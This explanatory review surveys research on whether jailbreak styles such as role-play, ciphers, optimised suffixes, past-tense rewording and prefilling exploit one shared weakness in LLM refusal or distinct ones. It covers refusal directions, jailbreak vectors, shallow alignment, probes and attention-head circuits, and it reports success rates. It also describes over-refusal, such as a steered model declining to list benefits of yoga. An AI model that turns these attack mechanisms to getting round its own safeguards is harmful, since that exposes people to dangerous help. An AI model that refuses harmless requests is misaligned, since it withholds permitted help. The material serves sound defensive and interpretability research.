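# Do different jailbreak transformations expose distinct weaknesses or one shared weakness?

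## What a jailbreak transformation is and what a shared weakness would mean

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons or committing fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. Most jailbreaks rewrite the plain request, for example by setting it inside a story, putting it into cipher, changing its tense or adding a string of characters that means nothing to a human reader.

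These rewritings look very different, but they all lead the model to answer requests it should have declined. Researchers disagree about whether they exploit one flaw in refusal or many. A developer can hope to fix a single flaw once, but if there are many, each new attack style may need its own defence.

### How a model learns to refuse

Models learn to refuse harmful requests late in training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and it learns harmful material along with the rest. Developers then fine-tune it on sample answers written by people. In the last stage, preference training, people rank or score answers, and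 the developer adjusts the model to give the preferred kind more often, which for a harmful request is a refusal.

In this procedure, the model has to learn when to refuse by generalising from examples, which are few compared with the pretraining text. The procedure doesn't delete the harmful knowledge or install an explicit rule about when to refuse. Too much of this training also leads to over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Many commercial services also run separate filters over prompts and answers, which can stop a harmful exchange even when the model complies.

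### How researchers score a jailbreak

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, write the attack as a function. A transformation T turns a harmful request P into a jailbreak prompt T(P), and the model M returns a response R = M(T(P)). A judge, which can be a person, another model or a simple rule, then decides whether R fulfils the original request P. The judge does not see T(P), because the transformation could hide what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as harmful compliance.

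This notation separates what the attacker wants from how the attacker asks for it. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) call these the hazard and the attack, and vary them independently. They sent 264 harmful requests across eleven hazards to eight open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), first in plain form and then transformed. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the transformed ones. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encodings, direct override commands and small changes to the text were all between 12.0% and 14.9%.

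A low attack success rate does not always mean that the model refused. Maple and colleagues point out that a model that cannot decode a cipher gives a harmless answer because of limited ability, not safety.

A high figure also doesn't always mean that refusal failed, because judges make mistakes. The automated judge in that benchmark marked 16.4% of harmful responses as safe and 37.9% of safe ones as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) had people check 6,642 responses that one automated judge had marked as harmful, and they rated 5,205 of them harmless. Four other automated judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. Errors also varied by attack, and they accounted for a disproportionate part of the apparent success of Best-of-N, which makes many randomly varied attempts and keeps the most promising result. Two attack styles can therefore seem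 to succeed on the same requests only because the judge mistakes harmless answers from both for harmful ones.

Comparing rates between studies is even harder. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published rates measure different quantities under the same name. For example, one study may try each attack once, while another keeps the best result of many tries. Xu and colleagues note that even when two rates are equal and correct, the attacks may exploit quite different vulnerabilities.

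A single jailbreak attempt rarely works on the newest commercial models. In November 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety tests of new models, put the chance that one attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Protection varies a good deal between developers. In July the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that its tests had failed to break Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but had broken Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

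### The main attack styles

An attack style is a class of transformation. The list below draws largely on the surveys by Xu and colleagues and by Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (*Guarding the Guardrails*, 2025).

- In role-play and fiction, the attacker asks the model to answer as a character, or within a story, to which the usual limits supposedly do not apply.
- With false authority, the attacker claims special privileges or tells the model that it is running in an unrestricted mode.
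- Persuasion covers argument, flattery, invented urgency and appeals to experts.
- Constraints on the answer dictate how the reply must begin, or rule out the phrases in which models usually refuse.
- Encoding and obfuscation put the request into a cipher, deliberate misspellings or fragments.
- Rewording keeps the request readable and changes its form, for instance its tense.
- Distraction buries the request among other tasks or in a very long prompt.
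- An optimised suffix is a string, often meaningless to people, that an automated search has found to make compliance more likely.
- In automated rewriting, a second language model redrafts the request in the light of each refusal.
- Multi-turn attacks approach the harmful request gradually over several messages.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the methodology paper for FAR.AI's leaderboard, describes jailbreaks as usually combining several basic techniques. This makes weaknesses harder to count, since one successful prompt may exploit two of them at once.

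### Two ways for safety training to fail

The best-known attempt to explain why such different tricks work is an early paper, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which traces jailbreaks to two failure modes of safety training.

One proposed weakness is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that puts these aims in conflict. For example, one attack dictates a cheerful opening for the answer. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. Based on the text the model saw in pretraining, a refusal is very unlikely to follow such an opening, so the model goes on to answer. Attacks that forbid the usual phrases of refusal also exploit competing objectives, as do role-play templates with dense instructions for playing the part.

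Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model has abilities that its safety training didn't cover, because pretraining includes far more kinds of text. For example, a model that has learned Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits) but has never seen an example of refusing a Base64 request may understand the request and answer it. Wei and colleagues also include other ciphers, split-up words and unusual output formats in this category.

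To test the account, they ran 30 methods, including controls, on 32 harmful requests and labelled the answers by hand. Some comparisons directly test the proposed mechanisms. On GPT-4, the dictated opening worked on 22% of requests, but on only 6% when they replaced it with "Hello!". Forbidding the language of refusal worked on 25%, but on none when they inverted the rules. Their main Base64 attack worked on 34% of requests with GPT-4, whereas the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to interpret the text.

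One result hints at separate weaknesses. A role-play template that worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 worked on none with Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which refused even a harmless request inside such a template. Wei and colleagues took this as evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically against harmful role-play. Base64 still worked on 38% of requests with the same Claude model, and at least one attack in the set succeeded on each of the 32 requests.

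The three researchers had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, and they acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. Their failure modes describe how training leaves gaps in a model's safety. Two gaps with different origins could still produce the same internal failure, a refusal signal that is too weak.

Later taxonomies also sort attacks by the flaw they exploit, but they differ in how many flaws they list. Peláez-González and colleagues add two categories, one for mixed attacks and one for a lack of robustness, where safety training included examples but too few to withstand small perturbations. Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, name four vulnerabilities. Two come from training, which covers some kinds of input thinly and teaches the model to go along with certain patterns of human behaviour. The other two come from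 the way a model processes and generates text. Its attention can be spread too thin over a long or cluttered prompt, and it tends to continue an answer the way it began.

Zhou and colleagues pair each vulnerability with its own defences, which implies that no single defence will fix them all. But they derived the pairing from their definitions of the vulnerabilities, and many of the 43 methods they classify have more than one label, including the best-known optimised-suffix attack, which has two. Maple and colleagues instead assign every attack to exactly one category, according to its dominant mechanism. The number of categories in a taxonomy depends on choices like these, so it cannot settle how many weaknesses a model has. To answer that, researchers have to examine which requests succeed under each attack, what happens inside the model and which defences against one attack also work against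 others.

### Looking inside a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activation. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

A direction is an arrow in that space. If x is an activation and r is an arrow of length one, the dot product x · r measures how far x extends along r. Researchers often find a direction by averaging the activations for one set of prompts and subtracting the average for another set. When the two sets are the same requests with and without an attack applied, the difference is a jailbreak vector, the average shift that the attack style produces.

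Steering means changing activations while the model runs. Adding a multiple of the direction r to an activation x shifts x along r, and replacing x with x − (x · r)r removes its component along r. If the model's behaviour changes, the direction has some causal influence on it. The refusal direction is so named because removing it suppresses refusal and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests.

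A probe reads a model's activations without changing them. It is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of the numbers in x, that learns to predict properties such as whether a request is harmful. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it.

Attention heads are the components within a layer that move information between tokens. For example, if an early word in the prompt names a poison, a head might carry that information to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Researchers can switch heads off one at a time to see which ones refusal depends on.

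### Three meanings of "one weakness"

The claim that jailbreaks share a weakness can be about behaviour (different attacks succeed on the same requests), mechanism (they act through the same internal cause), or remedy (one usable fix stops them all). One of these claims does not imply the next, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose a developer tries a role-play template and a cipher on ten harmful requests, and both succeed on the same four. The refusal training barely covered the topic of these four, so almost any attack works on them. Inside the model, however, the cipher prevents it from recognising the harm at all, while the role-play leaves recognition intact and weakens the step from recognition to refusal. The developer finds no repair that covers both. The two attacks succeed on the same requests but don't share a mechanism or a repair. The overlap comes from request difficulty,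 meaning how hard it is to get the model to comply with a given request, whatever the attack.

Two attacks can share a mechanism without succeeding on the same requests or having a practical fix in common. In a second hypothetical model, the role-play and the cipher both weaken the same internal refusal signal, but the role-play does so only for requests that fit naturally into a story, and the cipher only for requests short enough to survive encoding. Training on role-play examples teaches this model to recognize role-play but doesn't stop the cipher. Strengthening the signal directly would stop both attacks, but the model would also refuse harmless questions, making it unusable.

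Finally, suppose the two attacks succeed on different requests and through different internal causes, and the developer adds a filter that reads every answer and withholds the harmful ones. The filter stops both attacks even though they exploit unrelated weaknesses, so we can't infer from its success how either attack worked.

Researchers disagree mainly about mechanism, which has consequences for the other two. One view is that the attack styles differ only in appearance and all succeed by suppressing a single internal representation of refusal. Another is that they exploit separate flaws with separate internal causes, so repairing one does not fix the others. An intermediate view is that attacks interfere with different earlier steps in the model's processing, all of which feed into one decision to refuse.

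## The case for one shared weakness

Researchers who suspect a shared weakness think that safety training gives a model one rather thin mechanism for refusing, and that any input that disables this mechanism works as a jailbreak. The main evidence comes from experiments on the refusal direction, comparisons of the vectors that different styles of jailbreak produce, and measurements of which parts of an answer safety training changes.

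### The refusal direction

Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and their collaborators first looked for a "refusal circuit", the neurons and attention heads that make a model refuse. In a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), they say they found the rough outline of a circuit but learned little from it. They then turned to features, properties that a model represents as directions in its activations. They hypothesized that many different harmful requests all produce one "refusal feature", which then makes the model refuse. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

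The full paper, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tests both predictions on 13 open-weight chat models. The models come from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and range from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. For each model, the team ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. At each layer and token position they then computed a difference in means:

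r = μ − ν

Here μ is the average activation over the harmful instructions and ν is the average over the harmless ones. This gave one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. The team kept the candidate that worked best on a separate set of instructions. A good vector had to suppress refusal when removed, cause refusal when added, and otherwise change the model's behaviour little.

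In the removal test, the researchers removed the component along r from every activation, at every layer and token, so that the model could not represent that direction. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but after the removal they largely stopped refusing and gave harmful answers. In the addition test, the researchers added r at a single layer, and the models refused even harmless instructions. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

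A model might also stop refusing because the intervention damaged it. To check this, Arditi and colleagues built the removal into the models' weights and ran standard ability tests. In the largest model of each family, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions cover conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

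The edited models did not comply equally often. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B complied 79.2% of the time. The edited Llama 2 7B complied 79.9% of the time, but only 22.6% when the test included its default system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, including safety guidelines. The team's further analysis suggested that the wording of the guidelines did not fully explain the gap, and that model families may differ in how they respond to such instructions.

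These tests show that the direction can control refusal, but they involve no jailbreak prompts. Arditi and colleagues also studied one optimised suffix that works on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran the model on 128 harmful instructions that it normally refuses, using each instruction unchanged, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. Just before the model answered, its activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction for the unchanged instructions, and the random string made little difference. The suffix reduced this alignment so much that the activations looked like those for harmless instructions.

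The team traced part of the effect to the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads normally draw on the tokens of the harmful instruction. With the suffix attached, they drew on the suffix instead and contributed less to the refusal direction. The suffix, though meaningless to a person, therefore weakened the same internal signal that the researchers had removed by hand.

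Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof for such a direction and accept that their method for finding it is probably not the best one. They studied only one suffix on one model, and warn that the results may not hold for larger or proprietary models. They also don't know what the direction represents. It could stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, and the forum post adds that they don't fully understand how a model computes it from the text of a request. Later work has questioned whether a single direction is enough. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for different categories of refusal, though steering along any of them produces a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

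### Jailbreak vectors that work across styles

If attack styles share a mechanism, they should shift a model's activations in similar directions, and reversing the shift from one style should also stop the others. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested this with 352 harmful requests and 26 attack styles. They took most of the styles from *Jailbroken*, the 2023 paper on competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. The set includes role-play, distracting tasks, optimised suffixes, bans on common refusal phrases and requests split into pieces. It leaves out Base64, one other cipher and multi-turn attacks.

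The main experiments used four open-weight models that are fairly easy to jailbreak. For each attack style j that worked on a model, the researchers computed a jailbreak vector:

v_j = average over requests P of [a(T_j(P)) − a(P)]

Here T_j(P) is the request P rewritten in style j, and a(·) is the middle-layer activation at the last token of the instruction. They averaged over 282 requests and obtained 12 to 14 vectors per model.

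They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarities were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 in an earlier version of the study (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), and the averages for the four models are between 0.49 and 0.66 in the published version. The styles remain distinguishable, however. In the 2024 analysis, each style's shifts formed their own cluster, and in the two Vicuna models, related styles, such as different kinds of role-play, lay near each other.

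Some similarity could arise by chance, because transformer activations tend to point in similar directions. The published version therefore adds two control vectors. One comes from translating the requests into Italian, which rarely works as a jailbreak, and the other from contrasting happy and sad statements. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors than the jailbreak vectors were to each other, although the gap was smaller in one model, MPT 7B.

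To test causation, Ball and colleagues took 20 successful attacks of each style that they had not used to build that style's vector. They then subtracted one style's vector at every token while the model processed attacks of all styles. Every attack had succeeded before, so the starting success rate was 100%. The table gives the average success rate after subtraction, including results for a random vector of equal length and for a "residual" vector, which is a jailbreak vector without its harm-related component.

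| Model | After subtracting a jailbreak vector | After subtracting a residual vector | After subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

The vector from optimised suffixes is perhaps the most striking case. Ball and colleagues built it from meaningless strings, a different one for each request, yet subtracting it stopped every attack of every style in the three models where they tested it. Vectors also transferred between attacks that *Jailbroken* would assign to competing objectives and those it would assign to mismatched generalisation. Transfer was weaker between some pairs of styles. In MPT 7B, 55% of the attacks in one other style still succeeded after they subtracted the vector from requests for a Wikipedia article.

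The random vector also reduced attack success, but often by garbling the answer, whereas the jailbreak vectors usually produced a clear refusal. The choice of layer also mattered. In Qwen1.5 14B, 63% to 74% of attacks still succeeded with jailbreak vectors from an early layer, not far below the 77% with a random vector at that layer.

Ball and colleagues also added the vectors to the activations for 70 held-back requests. The models then complied 27% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and the vector, compared with at most 19% for a random vector. Because the vectors can both cause and prevent harmful compliance, the researchers concluded that the vectors capture at least part of what makes the attacks work. Critics object that a strong push towards refusal could stop attacks that succeed for different reasons.

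The published version also adds three Llama models, which resist most of the 26 styles. The researchers could test only two or three styles on each, including a strong attack that combines a fictional scenario, rules against refusing and an optimised suffix. When they subtracted a jailbreak vector, 0% to 18% of attacks succeeded, compared with 57% to 85% when they subtracted a random vector.

Steering this way also made the models less capable. MMLU scores fell by up to 2.8 points in the Vicuna and MPT models, by up to 5 points in the Llama models and by 16 points in Qwen, the model in which the vectors had stopped almost every attack. Ball and colleagues expect better choices of layer and strength to reduce this loss.

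### Do jailbreaks make requests look harmless?

A shared direction does not by itself explain what the attacks have in common. Ball and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks work by making a request seem less harmful to the model. They asked ChatGPT to turn each harmful request into a harmless one while keeping most of the words, and used the average difference in activations between the two versions as a harmfulness vector. Adding this vector made the models refuse harmless questions, so it has some influence on refusal.

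In most of the models, successful jailbreaks lowered the alignment with this vector at the end of the instruction, though the drop was much smaller in MPT 7B. But jailbreaks that caused larger drops did not reliably succeed more often. Adding distracting tasks or hiding the request among poems tended to lower this measure of perceived harm the most, yet the poem method succeeded only 33% of the time in Vicuna 13B. In Qwen1.5 14B, one role-play template lowered it less and succeeded 96% of the time.

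The residual vectors in the table offer a more direct test. The researchers made them by removing each jailbreak vector's component along the harmfulness vector. The residual vectors were still nearly as similar to each other as the originals, but in three of the four models they were much worse at stopping attacks. Ball and colleagues infer that suppressing perceived harm is a central and mostly shared mechanism, but not the only one. In MPT 7B, the residual vectors worked almost as well as the originals, so the attacks must have something else in common.

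The researchers concede that a single contrast between harmful and harmless prompts may miss part of how a model represents harm. If so, the residual vectors would still contain some of that representation. They also suggest that some attacks may succeed even when the model represents the request as harmful, because its training to follow instructions overrides refusal. Attack types they did not test may work quite differently.

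*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), a similar study of models that accept images as well as text, also supports a shared direction but explains it differently. It starts from the observation that adding an image to a harmful request makes these models more likely to comply. The researchers subtracted the average activation for refused requests from the average for answered requests. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they repeated this for nine combinations of dataset and image type, and every pair of resulting directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

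They then found a direction using just 50 answered and 50 refused requests, and removed the image's effect along it. Across five adversarial attacks not used to find the direction, success rates in LLaVA fell from 64–85% to 9–15%. Scores on three ordinary ability tests hardly changed. Adding the direction instead turned 68% to 80% of refusals into compliance.

Wei, Li and colleagues think that these models recognise the harm but fail to refuse. Many of the harmful answers contained safety warnings, and a probe could almost perfectly separate the activations for jailbroken requests from those for harmless ones. The defence acts only on the effects of images, so it does nothing against text-only jailbreaks. The researchers have not tested it on models above 19 billion parameters.

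### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

Another argument for a shared weakness is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and call the problem shallow safety alignment.

Refusals tend to begin the same way. On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues then forced the base version of the model, which had received no safety training, to begin its answers with a refusal phrase. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the base version of Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. After pretraining alone, these models usually continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training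 could achieve most of its effect by changing only the opening.

To see whether it does, the researchers compared the safety-trained and base versions of each model on a set of harmful answers. At each position k they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as they differ:

D_KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

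Here x is the request, y_<k is the harmful answer before position k, and π gives each model's probabilities for the next token. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would.

The usual training methods make this outcome likely. People who write sample answers rarely write one that starts to help with a crime and then stops to refuse. In preference training, the model gets feedback on its own answers, and once these reliably open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. The probability of a whole harmful answer h is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

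π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h_>1 | x, h₁)

Training can push this product to zero through the first factor alone and leave the second untouched.

Shallow alignment would explain why several quite different attacks work:

- In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57.0% of the time.
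- The search for an optimised suffix usually looks for a string that makes an agreeable opening more likely, so it targets the same few tokens.
- An attacker can also vary the settings that control randomness and sample many answers, until one happens not to open with a refusal.
- Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples changes its weights, so it isn't a jailbreak in the sense of an input, but it changes the first few tokens the most. With 100 such examples, six training steps raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

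Two attacks in *Jailbroken* fit the same pattern. One dictates how the model's answer opens and the other bans refusal phrases, so both keep the model from starting its answer with a refusal.

Qi and colleagues tested the explanation by training a model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal at varying points within the first hundred tokens, along with ordinary refusals and harmless material. The success rate of the five-token prefilling attack dropped from 42.1% to 2.8%. Attacks using optimised suffixes or unusual sampling settings also became less effective, although the examples contained neither. On the same 330 requests, the success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for suffixes and from 54.9% to 11.3% for sampling. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8%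 to 49.5%.

In a second test, the researchers protected the opening tokens by penalising changes to the first five during fine-tuning on harmful examples. The rate of harmful answers reached only 4.6% in Llama 2, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 1.9% in Gemma, compared with 81.6%.

Qi and colleagues say that shallow alignment does not explain every vulnerability and that adaptive attacks may defeat their methods. The model trained on recovery examples also remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, said in a Princeton University article, *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, that deeper alignment is necessary for robust defences but not sufficient.

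Later studies have developed the idea. The training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly overall as a standard method, including well into the answer. It also made models more resistant to prefilling. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. The activations at these tokens clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation improved as the answer got longer. The activations apparently still encode the harm at that stage, but the model continues the harmful answer.

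Together, these findings offer one possible account of how a jailbreak works. Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction just before the answer begins, when the model selects its first token. An attack that weakens the signal there makes the model less likely to open with a refusal. If the model then starts to comply, shallow training does little to stop it.

### What the position predicts

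For the overlap between attacks, the simplest version of this account makes a precise prediction. Suppose that each request P produces a refusal signal of strength s(P), that attack style j lowers the signal by an amount d_j, and that the model complies when the remainder is below a threshold θ. The attack then succeeds whenever

s(P) − d_j < θ

A stronger attack should therefore unlock every request that a weaker one does, however different the two look. In practice, the same style of attack will lower the signal more for some requests than for others, so the shared-weakness view predicts a strong correlation between the requests that different attacks unlock, rather than perfect nesting. Perceived harm alone is a poor candidate for the signal, since how much a jailbreak lowers it does not track success. A signal closer to the decision to refuse would fit better.

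The position also predicts that attacks will often transfer between models. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 models they examined, and Qi and colleagues found shallow alignment in both the Llama and Gemma families. If similar training produces the same weakness in each model, an attack that exploits it in one should often work on another, even one from a different developer, and should weaken the refusal signal in both. However, Arditi and colleagues consider it unclear how well prompts optimised on open-weight models transfer to closed ones.

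If jailbreaks exploit one shared weakness, training that strengthens the shared mechanism should also protect against held-out attacks, as the recovery examples did with suffixes and sampling. A detector that reads the shared component of the activations should likewise recognise jailbreak styles missing from its training data. Teaching a model to spot one role-play template may not have this effect. A defence that acted on the shared component and still failed against new styles would be strong evidence against a shared weakness.

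## The case for distinct weaknesses

Researchers who favour separate weaknesses point to gaps in safety training, such as too few examples in cipher, in the past tense or inside elaborate fiction. They argue that each attack style exploits a different gap, so the model fails for a different reason each time. Early results on Claude v1.3, which resisted a role-play template but not Base64, hinted at this. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, add that the reason may also vary with the request. The same attack style may work for requests about violence but fail for requests about cyberattacks.

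Most of the evidence for a shared weakness is also compatible with distinct weaknesses. A successful jailbreak ends with the model not refusing, so we would expect a weak refusal signal just before the answer, whatever caused it. The case for distinct weaknesses rests on what happens earlier, and the evidence comes from probes, attention heads and the number of directions that control refusal.

### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

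If successful jailbreaks share an internal feature, a probe trained to detect success under some attacks should also detect it under others. To test this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) rewrote each of 300 harmful requests with 35 attack methods, including personas, encodings, deliberate misspellings, instructions to begin the reply with set words, and an optimised suffix. With the plain versions, this made 10,800 prompts. Every request appears under every method, so researchers can separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the request.

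They ran the prompts on five open-weight models. Most methods rarely worked, and the best one differed between models.

| Model | Median success rate of the methods | Most successful method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 4% | Request framed as an encyclopedia article (35%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | Pretended developer mode (40%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | Dictated opening (14%) |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | Amoral persona (over 90%) |
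| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | Dictated opening (over 60%) |

The probes had to predict whether a prompt would succeed before the model had written a word. Their input x was the activation at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers. The simplest probe was linear:

ŷ = sigmoid(w · x + w₀)

Here w is a list of learned weights, w₀ is a constant, and the sigmoid function turns the sum into a probability of success. Kirch and colleagues also trained two non-linear probes, a small neural network and a small transformer, in case success depends on combinations of features that a weighted sum would miss. They used equal numbers of successful and failed prompts, so random guessing would score 50%.

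When the training data included every attack method, the probes were more than 80% accurate on new prompts for the two Llama models and Ministral, and at least 70% accurate for Gemma and Qwen. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and trained the probes ten times, leaving out a different method each time. On the method left out, mean accuracy was typically below 70% and often fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Only a small share of the probes exceeded 80%.

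A probe that had learned nothing relevant to the new attack would score about 50%, so the scores below chance suggest that a pattern associated with success under the familiar attacks is associated with failure under the new one. The non-linear probes failed too, so the linear probe's simplicity can't fully explain its failure. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit distinct features of the prompt's representation, with little or no overlap.

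Ministral was the exception, as its probes transferred consistently better to methods left out of training. Kirch and colleagues describe it as a model without explicit safety fine-tuning. That would fit the distinct-weakness view if the separate gaps come from safety training, because a model with little of it should have fewer gaps. But Ministral's probes also had many more successful jailbreaks to train on, which could explain the better transfer. In Llama 3.2 3B, the most successful method worked on only 42 of 300 requests (14%).

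To find out whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers used the probes to steer the models on 100 plain harmful requests. With the linear probe, they added or subtracted a multiple of w. With the non-linear probes, they changed each activation h in small steps:

h ← h − η ∂L/∂h

L measures how far the probe's output is from a chosen target, and η sets the size of the step. Steering towards predicted success nearly doubled the baseline rate of harmful answers. Steering away from it reduced harmful answers about as well as a simple round of safety fine-tuning. Steering with the small neural network worked better than with the linear probe and had little effect on general ability. So the probes had found features that influence compliance. But they were trained on all the attack methods together, so the steering results don't show that each method has its own cause.

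These results could be compatible with Ball and colleagues' finding that subtracting one attack style's vector can stop attacks of another style, even though the two seem to conflict. Ball and colleagues compared attacked prompts with plain ones, whereas Kirch and colleagues compared successful attacks with failed ones. All styles could push a model in roughly the same direction while different features determine whether the push is enough for a given request.

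Kirch and colleagues accept that there may be a universal feature their probes could not detect. Probes can also fail on new attacks for other reasons, such as having learned the wording of the attacks in their training data.

### Attention heads that matter for one attack

Probes do not show which parts of a model an attack depends on. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) looked for the parts that the past-tense attack depends on in four open-weight models. This attack rewrites a harmful request as a question about how people did something in the past.

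The researchers started with 100 harmful requests, generated 20 past-tense and 20 present-tense versions of each, and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. They then sampled one group of cases where the model refused the present-tense version but complied with the past-tense version, and another where it refused both.

For each group they built a circuit, a map of the components and connections that contribute most to the model's answer. They scored the connection from component u to component v roughly as follows:

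score(u → v) = (z_u − z′_u) × average gradient of L with respect to the input of v

In this formula, z_u is the output of u for the past-tense prompt and z′_u is its output for the present-tense prompt. L measures the change in the model's answer, and the researchers averaged the gradient of L over a series of steps between the two prompts. A connection scores highly if u's output differs between the two tenses and the answer is sensitive to that difference.

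Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections, trimmed the result further and compared the two circuits. They counted a head as vulnerable to the past-tense attack if it appeared only in the circuits for successful attacks. This left between 7 and 11 heads per model. As a causal test, they set these heads' outputs to zero and reran the attack. For Llama only, they also published lists made in the same way for two other attacks, an optimised suffix and LogiBreak, which rewrites the request as a formal logical expression.

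| Model | Past-tense success before and after zeroing | Past-tense heads | Suffix heads | LogiBreak heads | Heads on more than one list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% → 29% | 11 | 4 | 2 | One (past tense and suffix) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% → 41% | 7 | No list | No list | Unknown |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% → 34% | 9 | No list | No list | Unknown |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% → 22% | 10 | No list | No list | Unknown |

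Zeroing the listed heads cut the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with about 1 or 2 points for the same number of random heads. Some of the listed heads also carry information about tense. In Llama, a probe on a single head distinguished past from present with up to 77% accuracy. Park and colleagues suggest that these heads detect the past tense and mark the request as a historical question, which prevents the usual refusal.

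Of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, the past-tense and suffix lists share only one, in the first layer, and the LogiBreak list shares none with either. The shared head was poor at telling the tenses apart, and it still appeared in the circuit after the researchers retrained the model to resist the attack. They think it may have a general role, perhaps in starting a refusal. For this model and these three attacks, the published lists fit the distinct-weakness view well, but they provide no evidence about overlap in the other three models.

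Park and colleagues' method of making the lists also favours this result. They removed every head that appeared in the circuits for both successful and failed attacks, so they could have removed components common to many attacks before making any comparison. In Llama, the removed heads often matched general safety heads found by another method. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, all appeared in both circuits.

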